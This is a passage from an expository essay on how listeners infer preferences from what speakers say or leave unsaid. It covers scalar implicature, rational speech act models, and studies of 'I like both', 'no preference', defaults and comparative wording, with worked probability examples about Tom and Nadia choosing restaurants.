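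In *Scalar inference calculation through the lens of degree estimates*, Ronai and Xiang review several proposed explanations for the variation. Some concern the words themselves, such as whether the stronger one is extreme. Another is how relevant the stronger word usually is when people use the weaker one. The rate may also vary between uses of the same pair, which Aparicio and Ronai (2025) have begun to study.

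When someone states a preference, a listener shouldn't treat every silence alike. If Tom calls the Thai food "good", Nadia has little reason to think he is ruling out "excellent". But if she asks which of two restaurants he likes and he names only one, his silence about the other is stronger evidence that he turned it down, because her question mentioned both.

### What the speaker knows

*Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) tested whether listeners consider how much a speaker has been able to find out. Fifty online participants read short stories about three objects. In one, Laura has received three letters of a kind that almost always contain cheques. She phones to say how many she has looked at and that some of the letters contain cheques. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with cheques, from zero to three, according to how confident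 they were in each.

When Laura had looked at all three letters and said "some" had cheques inside, participants bet far less on three cheques than on two, so they took "some" to mean "not all". When she had looked at only one or two, they didn't bet reliably more on two than on three. The inference depended on whether she knew enough to say "all".

A second experiment, also with 50 people, replaced "some" with a number. Participants bet heavily on a total of one cheque if Laura had looked at all three letters and said that one had a cheque, but not if she had looked at only one letter. When she had looked at two letters and said that one had a cheque, participants bet more on a total of one than on a total of three, but not reliably more on one than on two. This makes sense, because she would have mentioned a second cheque if she had seen it, but the third letter might contain one.

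These comparisons leave out participants who didn't accept the set-up, for instance because they thought Laura knew about letters she hadn't looked at. There were quite a few of them. Even when Laura had looked at only two letters, participants bet an average of about $35 that she knew the exact total. When Goodman and Stuhlmüller included everyone and used each participant's own estimate of what Laura knew, the model's predictions still had a correlation of 0.95 with the average bets.

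A listener can therefore treat each unmentioned option separately. Suppose Nadia asks Tom which of the Thai, Indian and Ethiopian restaurants he likes, and he has eaten at the first two but never at the Ethiopian one. If he answers "the Thai one," that is evidence that he doesn't like the Indian restaurant, but not about whether he would like the Ethiopian one.

The model can also account for doubt about what Tom knows. In the restaurant example, suppose Nadia thinks there is an even chance that he has never tried the Indian one. If he hasn't, he will say "Thai" whether or not he would like Indian food there. If he has and likes both, he says "Thai" 25% of the time, as before. Averaging the two cases gives a 62.5% chance that he says "Thai" if he would like both. After he says it, the chance that he would like both is therefore 0.625 / 1.625, or 38%, up from 20%.

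### Why silence doesn't mean "the other one too"

The worked example left out another answer Tom could easily have given, "only the Thai one". Nadia reasoned that if Tom liked both restaurants, he would have said "both". She could equally have reasoned that if he liked only the Thai one, he would have said "only the Thai one", which leads to the opposite conclusion. Linguists call this the symmetry problem.

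Adding "only Thai" and "only Indian" to the list of answers, with neither harder to say than the others, weakens the inference. If Tom likes only the Thai restaurant, he now says plain "Thai" just a third of the time. With all three situations equally likely, the chance that he likes both if he says "Thai" rises from 20% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.33), or 43%.

In the version of the model that Cremers and colleagues use, the speaker also allows for what the listener already expects, and silence about an option can then make the listener more confident that the speaker likes it. Suppose Nadia starts out 60% sure that Tom likes both restaurants. When he says "Thai", ruling out the situations where that is false takes her to 75%. Tom can foresee this, so he has little need to mention the Indian restaurant if he likes both, and good reason to say "only" if he likes just the Thai one. In the model, he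 then says plain "Thai" 30% of the time when he likes both and 20% of the time when he likes only Thai. Hearing it therefore takes Nadia to 0.18 / 0.22, or 82%. Cremers and colleagues call this anti-exhaustivity, and they doubt that people talk or listen this way.

One traditional answer is to count "both", but not "only Thai", as something the speaker might have said. The rational speech act model can explain the difference by effort. If "Thai but not Indian" takes more effort to say than "both", people will more readily leave out "not Indian" than "and Indian".

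Cremers and colleagues told participants that Alex could buy a sandwich for lunch, or a sandwich and a soup together at a discount. The researchers varied the price of the deal from $12, which made the soup free, to $19, which saved her $1. Participants first estimated how likely Alex was to have the soup too, given that she ordered the sandwich. One group, acting as listeners, then asked Alex what she ordered, heard either "The sandwich" or "The sandwich and the soup", and made the estimate again. The other group learned what she had ordered and typed the answer they thought she would give.

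Of the 72 people who had to describe an order of both, none typed just "the sandwich". Of the 147 who heard "The sandwich", only 15 raised their estimate for the soup. These 15 tended to have low first estimates, so their answers look more like careless use of the slider than anti-exhaustivity. People therefore avoid the odd use that the simple model predicts, even when the discount makes the soup very likely.

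Effort doesn't explain this well. The answers that mentioned both items averaged 35.8 characters and the answers that ruled out the soup averaged 35.7, so neither was easier to type. When Cremers and colleagues compared nine versions of the model, the basic one fitted worst. The best two fitted equally well until the researchers required the models to treat the two longer answers as equally effortful, and then one fitted clearly better.

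That version treats "the sandwich" as ambiguous between its literal meaning and "only the sandwich". The speaker uses it only when both meanings would answer the question correctly. If Tom likes both restaurants and is trying to answer in full, he can't say "Thai", because Nadia might hear "only Thai". So if he says "Thai", either he doesn't like the Indian restaurant or he wasn't trying to tell her about it. Cremers and colleagues conclude that the grammar of the sentence supplies part of the exhaustive reading, as if it contained a silent "only", so listeners don't have to infer all of it.

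Westera (2022), in *Attentional Pragmatics*, offers a different explanation, that listeners infer an option was turned down because the speaker didn't draw attention to it, not because he didn't claim that it holds. If Tom says "Thai, and possibly the Indian", he doesn't claim to like the Indian restaurant, but he has brought it up, and nobody would think he was turning it down.

Speakers were also somewhat more likely to rule out the soup explicitly when they thought people would expect it. So if Tom is considerate and known for loving Indian food, he would say "only the Thai one", because he knows what Nadia will otherwise assume. Listeners who gave a higher first estimate also gave a higher one after hearing "The sandwich", by about 5 points for every extra 10.

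Studies disagree about how large this effect is. Schreiber and Onea (2021), in *Are Narrow Focus Exhaustivity Inferences Bayesian Inferences?*, varied people's expectations and the number of options, and Cremers and colleagues report that neither made much difference. Degen and colleagues found only a small effect with sentences such as "Some of the marbles sank". Marbles thrown into a lake will almost certainly all sink, but readers mostly took "some" to mean "not all" anyway. Degen and colleagues suggest that such a remark makes listeners suspect the situation is unusual. Likewise, if Tom, who loves Indian food, names only the Thai restaurant, Nadia might suspect that something is wrong with that particular Indian restaurant.

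Cremers and colleagues think their listeners inferred too little from the silence. No speaker said "the sandwich" for an order of both soup and sandwich, so in their view a listener who knew this would put the chance of soup close to zero, whatever she had expected. This is a little harsh, because with only 72 people, the true rate of saying "the sandwich" for both could be as high as 4%. About half of the people describing an order of just a sandwich said so without "only" or "just". A listener who was 90% sure of the soup beforehand could then reasonably still think it about 40% likely, but one who started at 50% should drop to about 7% or lower.

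### Whether listeners reason this way

Frank and Goodman's evidence for the model was that its results matched people's judgments in a game with 745 online participants, each of whom saw three objects that differed in two ways, such as colour and shape. They did not claim that people do this arithmetic consciously.

Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may use one word says "blue". He probably means the blue square, because he could have picked out the blue circle by saying "circle". By the formula above, he says "blue" half the time when he means the blue square and a third of the time when he means the blue circle, so the listener should be 60% confident that he means the square. One group of participants bet on which word a speaker would use, and another bet on which object a speaker meant. A third group heard only that the speaker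 had used an unknown word, so their answers showed which objects stood out regardless of the word. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' bets and 0.99 with the listeners'.

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) found in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* that the second figure is less impressive than it looks. In about a third of Frank and Goodman's trials the word fitted only one object, and in about 40% reasoning could not identify the object. About 17% were like the blue square. So they ran a larger version with 3,374 participants and compared the model with a simpler one, in which the listener considers only which objects fit the word and how much each stands out.

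Speakers behaved as Frank and Goodman had said. When one word was more informative, they chose it about 97% of the time if it named a shape and 89% if it named a colour. But across all trials, the simpler model matched listeners' choices slightly better (a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87). In trials like the one with the blue square, listeners picked the intended object 49% of the time after a colour word and 46% after a shape word, about what guessing would produce. A second experiment, with 960 listeners, had mixed results. With one set of pictures, 64% picked the intended object after a colour word, close to what the model predicts, but only 45% did after a shape word.

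These results are a serious problem for the claim that listeners routinely work out what else a speaker could have said, but less of a problem for Nadia's inference about the Indian restaurant. In the picture game, listeners have to think of the word "circle" themselves and see that it would have been better. Nadia named both restaurants in her question, and "both" is an obvious answer. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's participants also had an obvious alternative in "all", and the model predicted their bets well. Its correlation with the average bets was 0.96 among people who accepted the set-up, though the typical correlation for individuals was 0.75.

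The reply to the objection is that neither of the model's two uses requires Nadia to do the arithmetic in her head. One use is to calculate how much a given silence supports a conclusion under stated assumptions about what speakers do, just as a table of odds gives the value of a card player's hand without describing how anyone plays. The other is to predict average judgments, which the model does well in some settings and no better than a simpler rule in others.

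The assumptions matter more than the exact figures. Goodman and Stuhlmüller got the best fit to their results when they assumed that speakers favour the more informative answer much more strongly than in the worked example. With their value, Tom would almost always say "both" if he liked both, so his saying "Thai" would leave only a 7% chance that he did. Nadia can't know which value suits Tom, but she may have heard him answer this sort of question before. If he usually names the first thing he thinks of, the higher figure from the worked example suits him better.

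## Reading "I like both", "no preference" and other indirect statements

Suppose Nadia asks, "Thai or Indian?" and Tom says, "I like both." He has told her outright that he likes both cuisines, so she doesn't have to interpret his silence about either one. Most people guess that he likes Thai food less than if he had simply said "Thai."

### "I like both"

Overton (2023) tested this in seven preregistered experiments, reported in *Social and Informational Inferences*, a Bocconi University dissertation. Participants read someone's answer and guessed how much that person liked each option, from 0 (extremely dislikes) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (extremely likes). In the first experiment, 446 people imagined suggesting billiards or a museum to a new acquaintance. Their average guess for billiards was 79 if the acquaintance said they preferred billiards, 71 if the answer was that they liked both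 and 65 if it was that the two were "the same to them".

In the second experiment, 601 people imagined offering a friend restaurant A or restaurant B. One group were told only that the friend's phone had broken, so their guesses show what people assume when they get no answer. Everyone then learned that they had forgotten to mention a third restaurant, C, and chose where to take the friend.

| The friend's answer | Guessed liking for A | Guessed liking for B | Participants who chose C |
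|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose A | 83.9 | 59.2 | 4% |
| Likes both A and B | 72.6 | 71.8 | 22% |
| A and B are the same | 66.2 | 66.2 | 40% |
| No answer (broken phone) | 67.3 | 65.8 | 32% |

"I like both" raised the guess for A by only 5 points over no answer, while naming A raised it by 17. More than a fifth of those who heard "I like both" then passed over two restaurants their friend liked in favour of one the friend had never seen. People also look beyond two recommended options when choosing only for themselves. Overton asked 300 students to imagine getting advice on Greek islands from a Greek friend. When the friend said he would go to island A, 45% wanted to keep reading about other islands, compared with 64% when he said he would go to either A or B.

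Naming a favourite can also make people avoid the other option. Overton told the billiards group that the billiards hall was closed, so they had to buy tickets for either the museum or a comedy club that nobody had discussed. When the acquaintance had preferred billiards, 77% chose the comedy club, compared with 29% when the acquaintance had liked both. So "I like both" lowers people's guess for the favourite but makes them less likely to avoid the other option.

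When a friend has three restaurants to choose from, people's guesses about C depend on how many of the others the friend names. Among 445 participants, the average guess for C was 58 if the friend preferred A, but only 37 if the friend preferred "either A or B". A friend who names one restaurant may just be giving a favourite, while one who names two seems to be listing everything acceptable, so leaving C out looks more like turning it down. The guess for A fell as the friend named more restaurants, from 86 for A alone to 78 for A or B and 70 for all three.

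Overton's explanation is that people who hear "I like both" think the speaker is unsure. In an experiment with 452 people, a friend gave an opinion on three jackets. Participants rated the friend's certainty at 5.3 out of 7 if the friend liked only the first jacket, 4.7 if the friend liked two and 3.0 if all three. In a statistical model, this perceived doubt accounted for about half of the fall in guessed liking when the friend liked all three jackets, and about a third when the friend liked two.

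Overton then added the doubt directly in a study with 803 new participants, some of whom also read that the friend was unsure whether they liked the jacket "just a little" or really loved it. Participants who didn't read that sentence guessed 85 when the friend liked one jacket and 76 when the friend liked two. Those who did read it guessed 72 and 71. This fits the explanation, but the added sentence also raises the possibility that the friend likes the jacket only a little, which alone would lower a high guess more than a moderate one.

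### Whether the lower guess is a mistake

Overton calls the lower guess a mistake because a person can like A just as much when they also like B. But whether it is a mistake depends on when people say "I like both". Suppose, as in the arithmetic on menus, that ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and Tom is considering two cuisines. He says "I like both" whenever he rates both above 5, and otherwise names his favourite. His rating of each cuisine then averages 7.5 when he says "I like both", while his rating of Thai averages only 6.1 when he says "Thai". Nadia should therefore guess higher for Thai when she hears "I like both" than when she hears "Thai".

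But suppose Tom says "I like both" to be agreeable whenever he likes the two about equally, however much or little that is. Likings that are nearly equal average 5, while a clear favourite averages about 6.7, so Nadia is then right to guess lower.

Overton's last experiment checked what real speakers mean. Participants looked at the Yelp pages of two barbecue restaurants in Memphis, picked the sentence they would say to a friend and rated both restaurants. Other participants saw the same pages and predicted the average ratings given by people who had picked a particular sentence, with a bonus for the closest predictions. The two rounds included 2,411 people after exclusions.

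| Sentence | Speakers' rating of the restaurant they liked more | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| "I would prefer" one of them | 81.9 | 82.2 |
| "I would like both" | 80.6 | 78.3 |

Speakers who said they liked both restaurants rated their top one about as highly as speakers who said they preferred one. The predictors expected a larger gap, and all of their error came from underestimating the ratings of speakers who said they liked both. They made no reliable error about speakers who said the restaurants were "the same to me".

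The error is only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the evidence for it is fragile. Because Overton had added a second round of data, he required a p-value below 0.03. He reports 0.026, but the test statistic printed beside it (t = −1.86) would normally give a p-value of about 0.06. He had also dropped 201 participants whose ratings contradicted the preference they had stated or the one they had been asked to predict for. When he instead moved most of them to the group their ratings matched, the p-value was 0.046, which is above his threshold.

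The scoring may also have produced some of the gap. Overton counted the higher of each participant's two ratings. Suppose half of the speakers who like both give the restaurants 82 and 78, and the other half give them 78 and 82. The average for each restaurant is 80, so a predictor who gets both averages right scores 80. The speakers score 82, because each one's higher rating is 82. The predictor would seem to underestimate the speakers' ratings by 2 points. This doesn't happen when all the speakers prefer the same restaurant, because everyone's higher rating is for that restaurant. The rule also raises the scores of predictors who guess different figures for the two restaurants, so the size of the distortion is hard to know.

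The scenarios in the first two experiments had no real speakers, so nobody can say how much of the 7 to 11 point fall was mistaken. In Memphis the true difference was 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. That gives Nadia a reason to take "I like both" more or less at face value.

Overton's results resemble the finding in *Who Likes It More?* that people think someone with a shorter list likes each option on it more. Marketing professionals made the same inference, and the paper warns that sellers may set prices too high for customers with short lists. Whether the inference is sound depends on how people choose what to list. If Tom lists only his top few of ten cuisines, a shorter list does mean he likes each one more on average, because every cuisine he adds is one he likes less. But if he lists everything he rates above 7, the items average 8.5 however long the list is, and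 a short list means only that he likes fewer things.

In a follow-up with 1,020 people, Overton also varied whether the friend chose from three restaurants or five. This had no consistent effect on guessed liking, in line with *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others’ Preferences*.

### "I have no preference"

*You Must Have a Preference* (Kim, Zwebner and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies of exchanges in which one person says something like "I have no preference, you choose." Some involved imagined decisions and some real ones. Hearers concluded that the speaker did have a preference and was keeping it back. They found the decision harder and liked the speaker less. Believing the speaker should have made the decision easier, because they could simply have chosen what they liked. Instead, they guessed that the hidden preference was probably unlike their own, so they chose something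 they liked less and enjoyed it less. Speakers didn't expect these effects.

It is reasonable to suspect that Tom has a preference, because people often hide theirs to be polite. In The Conversation's *Decision-making experts explain how to avoid arguments over where to get dinner*, Peggy Liu and Kate Min describe an experiment in which they stopped pairs of people walking together on a campus and had one invite the other to dinner by text, with a choice of two restaurants. Many of those invited replied that anything would be fine, but separately told the researchers that they had a preference. According to Overton's summary of this work, people hide their preferences because they want to seem easygoing and think that withholding them makes the decision easier.

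It doesn't follow that the hidden preference differs from the hearer's. Suppose Nadia wants Thai food and thinks Tom is equally likely to want Thai or Indian. If he knows what she wants, he can agree at no cost but would have to contradict her to ask for Indian. Say he speaks up 80% of the time when they agree and 20% of the time when they don't. Hearing "no preference", she should then think it 80% likely that he wants Indian:

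$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 80\%$$

But if Tom has no idea what she wants, he has no more reason to hide one preference than the other, so his politeness is no evidence that they disagree. The chance stays at 50%.

Nadia's guess can leave her worse off if she acts on it. Suppose she rates Thai 8 and Indian 6 but books Indian for Tom's sake. If he meant what he said, she loses 2 points and he gains nothing. If he was hiding a wish for Thai, they both lose. He gains only if he wanted Indian, and if that is no more likely than his wanting Thai, she gives up 2 points for no expected gain to him.

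In CU Boulder's *Should we see 'Barbie' or 'Oppenheimer?'* (2023), Alix Barasch, one of the researchers, says that claiming to have no preference makes hearers like the speaker less because they don't believe the claim, not because their choice becomes harder. If the indifference seems genuine, the choice is still harder, but the hearer doesn't think less of the speaker. Barasch calls the loss of goodwill a tiny difference that could add up over time.

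The researchers interviewed in Lanzrath and Holz's *Why Declaring Your Dinner Choice Matters* said that closeness had made no difference, though close friends might be expected to know when to believe each other. They suggested that everyday wants change with mood and hunger, so even a partner of many years could have an unknown preference tonight. The effects were stronger when the person deciding had only a weak preference. Similarly, the American Marketing Association's *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner?* (2021) reports Liu and Min's finding that people who strongly want a particular option are happy for the other person not to state a preference.

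Someone who really doesn't mind can still say something useful. The researchers suggest ruling out an option, mentioning the kind of food they usually enjoy, or offering to take turns ("you pick this weekend and I'll pick the next"). They predict that taking turns would help because it gives the other person a legitimate reason to choose what they want.

*I'd Like Anything But Anchovies*, a conference poster by Wang and Donnelly (2024), reports six preregistered studies of ruling something out, with 3,601 participants. In one scenario, a companion had no preference about music, liked "anything but" a named style, or liked one style best. Listeners found the decision easier when the companion rejected an unpopular style than when the companion expressed no preference. Yet hearing that someone dislikes an unpopular thing tells the listener very little, because most people dislike it too. Listeners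 also felt more similar to the companion after hearing the rejection. This suggests that "no preference" is hard to deal with partly because listeners fear that the other person's tastes are different, and that a trivial shared dislike can reduce that fear.

### Accepting a default

When Tom says "no preference", he leaves the decision to Nadia. Someone who accepts a default may likewise be leaving the decision to whoever set it. If a caterer's lunch comes with salad unless people ask for fries, and Tom eats the salad, he may like salad or may just have gone along with the caterer. People generally allow for this by inferring a stronger preference when someone switched to an option than when they got it by default.

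Liu, McKenzie and Schachner, in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, argue that people make this allowance only when the default could also explain the choice. In their 2025 study, 120 American adults read about children choosing between broccoli and chocolate at school. A star marked the bowl that the parents had picked as a good choice. The children knew this but could take either snack. Participants said which snack each child liked more and whether by a lot or a little, and the researchers combined these answers into a scale from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more).

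When the parents had marked chocolate and a child took broccoli anyway, the average answer was 1.43, a clear preference for broccoli. When the parents had marked broccoli, it was 2.05, a mild preference. For children who took chocolate, the parents' choice made almost no difference (3.87 if they had marked chocolate and 3.84 if they had marked broccoli). Liu and colleagues explain that a child might eat broccoli to follow the parents' advice, whereas a parent who marks chocolate is giving permission to indulge, so taking the chocolate still looks like a matter of taste.

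A simpler explanation gives much the same pattern. Suppose people expect 80% of children to prefer chocolate, and think a child follows the star 30% of the time and their own taste otherwise. If the star is on the broccoli, every child who prefers broccoli takes it, and so do 30% of those who prefer chocolate. The chance that a broccoli-eater prefers broccoli is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 45%. The other cases work the same way:

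| Snack taken | Bowl with the star | Average answer in the study (1 = broccoli, 4 = chocolate) | Chance that the child prefers the snack taken, in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | Broccoli | 2.05 | 45% |
| Broccoli | Chocolate | 1.43 | 100% |
| Chocolate | Chocolate | 3.87 | 93% |
| Chocolate | Broccoli | 3.84 | 100% |

Here the star influences the children equally whichever bowl it marks, but it matters less for chocolate because most children who take chocolate wanted it anyway. The study doesn't show whether participants thought of a chocolate default as permission or just expected children to like chocolate. Under both explanations, people weigh the default against what they already believe.

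The chocolate answers were so close to the top of the scale that a difference might not have shown up. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 120 people and a scale from −100 (broccoli) to 100 (chocolate). For children who took broccoli, the average answer was −26 when it was the default and −70 when it wasn't. For children who took chocolate, the two averages were 86 and 81.

Liu and colleagues point out that the star worked more like a recommendation than a true default, because every child still had to pick a snack. With a true default, someone can end up with an option by doing nothing, so inaction is another rival explanation. Children aged seven and eight also reversed the adult pattern. The parents' choice affected what these children inferred when a child took chocolate but not when a child took broccoli. The researchers suggest that children may not see a parent's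 advice as a strong reason to eat something they don't want.

Nadia wants to know whether Tom likes the caterer's salad. If she expected him to prefer fries and thinks he tends to take what comes, she learns little from seeing him eat the salad. If he asked for it when fries were the default, she can be much more confident that he likes it.

### "Just as good as"

Word order can suggest a preference even when a speaker describes two options as equal. "Indian is just as good as Thai" and "Thai is just as good as Indian" both mean that the two are equally good. But in the first, Thai seems to be the standard that Indian food has to meet, so a listener may conclude that Thai is the speaker's usual favourite.

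In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with statements about mathematical ability. In their first experiment, 597 American adults read a short report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Half read that girls do as well as boys, and the rest read that boys do as well as girls. Everyone then chose which group was "naturally more skilled" and copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most.

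| | Chose boys after "girls do as well as boys" | Chose boys after "boys do as well as girls" |
|---|---|---|
| Did not cite a statement of equality | 77% | 35% |
| Cited a statement of equality | 51% | 29% |

The group named second, as the standard of comparison, therefore gained among both kinds of reader, though less among those who cited the wording. To find out whether readers were drawing an implicature, Holmes and colleagues also gave them questions about two invented peoples, the Balurians and the Arigans, who had done equally well on several tests. They asked, for example, whether a journalist who privately believes that Arigans are better runners is more likely to write that Balurians are just as good as Arigans, or the reverse. Readers who had chosen the group named second as better at maths answered 80% of such questions as the implicature predicts, and the other readers 70%.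 Guessing would give 50%, so most people could see the implication, and those who saw it more reliably were somewhat more likely to be influenced by it.

The readers who cited the wording were about as good at these questions as those who didn't, so they hadn't just missed the hint. Holmes and colleagues think that they noticed it, recognised a stereotype and resisted. If so, people should have no reason to resist without a stereotype. A later experiment, with 395 participants, compared children from Wyoming and Montana, whom people had judged about equally good at maths beforehand. After reading that Wyomingites do as well as Montanans, 65% thought Montanans were better, compared with 43% after reading the reverse. Whether they cited the wording made no reliable difference. This fits the explanation, but Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for resistance is indirect, because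 it depends on comparing separate experiments and on reasons that people gave after answering.

An experiment on children from Alberta and Manitoba shows that readers also take in the literal message that the two groups do equally well. Among those who read no report, 73% thought Albertans were better at maths, a bias the researchers hadn't expected. That fell to 58% after a report that Manitobans do as well as Albertans, which makes Albertans the standard, and to 45% after a report that Albertans do as well as Manitobans.

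Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie offered a general account of such effects in 2006. Speakers don't choose at random between logically equivalent sentences, so their choice "leaks" information about what they think. Ground beef that is 75% lean is also 25% fat, but people tend to mention whichever quality is higher than usual. A shopper who reads "75% lean" can reasonably suspect that the beef is leaner than most. Defaults also leak information, because people who favour organ donation are more likely to make it the default.

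It is reasonable to draw inferences from wording if speakers' preferences affect how they word things. Suppose four out of five people who favour Thai food would say "Indian is just as good as Thai", but only one in five who favour Indian food would. A listener who started at even odds should then be 80% confident that the speaker favours Thai. If speakers chose the order at random, the listener should stay at even odds. In the experiments, the researchers assigned the order at random, so it carried no information about any writer's views, but readers could not have known this.

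Even when the wording reveals that the writer believes boys are better at maths, a reader who concludes that they are is making a further inference, because the writer may be wrong. A remark about one's own tastes doesn't require that inference. If Tom's wording reveals that he thinks Thai is the better cuisine, Nadia has learned something about his preferences, which is what she wanted to know.

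She should still check whether the wording was Tom's. If she had asked, "How does Indian compare with Thai?", she would have made Thai the standard, and she could learn nothing about his standard from the answer "It's just as good." Even if he chose the order, it is only a hint of a small difference between two things he called equal, and he can cancel it by adding, "and Thai is just as good as Indian."

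## Judging whether the rejected option is disliked

People also make Nadia's mistake about Indian food when they hear that a friend chose a lake holiday over a city break and conclude that she'd dislike the city. That inference is sound only if most people who choose the lake over the city dislike cities. This could happen because people dislike most holidays, or because people who like lakes tend not to like cities.

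### The chance of liking both

Suppose a person likes a share $p$ of all options and chooses between two drawn at random. Assume for now that liking one has no bearing on liking the other. The person will take an option they like over one they don't, so they reject an option they like only when they like both, which has probability $p^2$. Someone who likes half of all options likes the rejected one 25% of the time, and someone who likes four in five likes it 64% of the time.

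If a person likes four in five options, rejecting one raises the chance that they dislike it from 20% to 36%. But a rejected option is still more likely to be liked than disliked unless $p$, the share of options the person likes, is below about 71%, where $p^2$ falls under half.

The chance that the person likes the rejected option is higher than $p^2$ in two cases. If their choices are partly random, the chance lies between $p^2$ and $p$, because nothing can be inferred from a random choice. If the listener knows that the person likes the option they chose, she can rule out the cases in which they like neither. This raises the chance from 25% to 33% when $p$ is 50%, and from 64% to 67% when $p$ is 80%.

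### What dissimilarity could add

Lakes and cities are very different, and a listener may feel that this makes dislike more likely. It does if the two likings have a negative correlation, meaning that people who like one are less likely than others to like the other. Suppose the same share $p$ of people like each option, and that half of them choose each. With a correlation of $r$, the chance becomes

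$$P(\text{likes the rejected option}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

When half of people like each option and liking one is uncorrelated with liking the other, the chance that a person likes both is 25%. A correlation of −0.4 lowers that chance to 15%, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to 35%. At −1, nobody likes both.

When most people like each option, dissimilarity between the options can only slightly lower the chance that someone likes both. If 80 people in 100 like lakes and 80 like cities, only 20 dislike each, so at least 60 must like both, however opposite the two seem. That is only 4 fewer than if the two likings were unrelated, and the correlation between them can't go below −0.25.

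Pollmann and Scheibehenne (2015), in *An Information Theory Account of Preference Prediction Accuracy*, asked couples which items in various domains they liked. The shares below come from their paper. The other columns apply the arithmetic to those shares as if every item in a domain were equally popular.

| Domain | Share of items people liked | Chance of liking the rejected item if likings are unrelated | Lowest possible chance |
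|---|---|---|---|
| Cuisines | 79.5% | 63% | 59% |
| Holidays | 74% | 55% | 48% |
| Films | 60% | 36% | 20% |
| Kitchenette designs | 40.6% | 16% | 0% |

So if someone chooses one of two kitchenettes, a listener can reasonably suppose that they dislike the other, but the same inference isn't reasonable for two cuisines. The shares depend on the items, though. The 60% figure comes from ten well-known films, and another group liked only 47% of a different set of forty films.

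Averages also hide differences between people. In one of the studies, 47 newlyweds would have ordered every dish on the menu. If half of all diners like every cuisine and the other half like 60% of them, the average is 80%, but the average chance of liking the rejected cuisine is 68%, not the 64% it would be if every diner liked 80%. The chance for a particular speaker depends on how much of the domain that speaker likes.

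### What people infer

Barasz, Kim and John (2016), in *The Role of (Dis)similarity in (Mis)predicting Others' Preferences*, report five studies of how people infer from someone's choice what that person thinks of the other options. People sensibly expected others to like options similar to the one they had chosen, but they also expected others to dislike very different options, which isn't a sensible inference.

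Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, describes an experiment in which participants predicted whether a man named Joe would like a city holiday or a mountain one. Of those who knew nothing about Joe's holidays, 9.8% predicted that he disliked cities. Others learned that he had once holidayed at a lake. They expected him to like the mountains, and 33% predicted that he disliked cities.

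The rise from 9.8% to 33% is hard to justify. Suppose 9.8% of people dislike cities and all of them would choose a lake instead. If half of all people choose the lake, at most 19.6% of those who choose it dislike cities. For that share to reach 33%, fewer than three in ten people would have to choose the lake. Even this calculation is generous to the participants, since a man who went to a lake may never have considered a city.

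The share of participants who predict dislike isn't the probability that each of them would assign to it. But this difference makes the result look worse, because someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that Joe dislikes cities should still predict that he likes them. If everyone had reasoned that way, hardly anyone in either group would have predicted dislike.

In her doctoral dissertation, *The Continuum of Choice*, Barasz (2016) calls the inference that a rejected option is disliked "a pervasive and systematic prediction error". "Systematic" seems right, but "pervasive" is a little strong for the lake experiment, where two thirds of the participants who knew about the lake did not predict that Joe disliked cities.

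People don't apply the same reasoning to themselves. They readily say that they enjoy both rustic lakes and chic cities, or both scholarly documentaries and action thrillers. In an experiment on films, nearly seven in ten people switched to a dissimilar film with a better star rating rather than a similar film with a worse one. Barasz and colleagues found that people failed to predict such choices by others. Preferring a good thriller to a poor documentary doesn't prove that someone likes thrillers, just as rejecting Indian food doesn't prove that someone dislikes it. But these choices do show that a listener who assumes documentary lovers avoid thrillers will often be wrong about what they'll watch. Kim thinks online grocers make a similar mistake when they replace an out-of-stock item with the most similar one, even if it's worse.

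The error also remained when participants could earn a bonus for correctly predicting what another participant liked, so they weren't just answering carelessly. But the bonus doesn't rule out that participants treated the lake as a hint. By Grice's maxim of relevance, they could have assumed that Joe's lake holiday was mentioned because it had some bearing on cities, and the bonus gave them a reason to use the hint.

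### A belief in narrow tastes

Barasz and colleagues attribute the error to a belief that other people like a narrow, uniform range of things. Kim describes the known choice as an anchor point. People expect the chooser to like an option less the further it seems from that point, and to actively dislike it if it seems far enough away.

The belief would justify the inference if it were true. Suppose Joe likes exactly three of ten kinds of holiday, and two of them are lakes and mountains. He likes only one of the other eight, so the chance that he likes cities is 12.5%, down from 30% before we knew he liked lakes and mountains. If he likes seven of the ten, he likes five of the other eight, and the chance is 62.5%, down from 70%. The couples who rated holidays for Pollmann and Scheibehenne were much closer to the second case. They liked 74% of the holidays on a list that included city trips,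 cruises and skiing, although there were only 20 couples, all friends and acquaintances of the research assistants who recruited them.

A listener with a more accurate picture of other people's tastes would raise her estimate for options similar to the known choice, because people who like lakes probably like mountains more than average. For less similar options, her estimate would fall towards the share of people in general who like them. It would go below that share only if she had evidence that the two tastes conflict. The participants mistakenly treated a lack of similarity as evidence of conflict.

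Kim found that people's predictions improved when she asked them to remind themselves how broad their own interests were and use that experience as a guide. The hint was still there, so this also counts against the idea that participants were only following it. She also recommends thinking about a hundred people instead of one. Someone who asks how many of a hundred lake holidaymakers would dislike a night in the city will find it hard to imagine that they are all the same type.

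Using oneself as a guide has its own risk. Orhun and Urminsky (2013) found in *Conditional Projection* that people's own evaluations influence their beliefs about others whose choices they already know. The reminder should help a listener remember that people like many different things, but it doesn't show her which things they like. If she hates cities herself, she may too easily believe that Joe does.

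A more specific statement of preference may make listeners more likely to infer dislike of the other options. Luo and colleagues found that people feel they learn more from hearing that someone else likes fusion jazz than from hearing that the person likes jazz, but see no such difference in their own statements. A listener who thinks "fusion jazz" sums up someone's taste will probably be quicker to rule out everything else, though Luo and colleagues' summary of their results doesn't address dislike.

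These errors matter most when nobody checks the conclusion. Kim's example is a terminally ill patient who once chose an aggressive treatment. Her doctor might assume she rejects palliative care and never discuss it with her properly.

### Learning from likes and from dislikes

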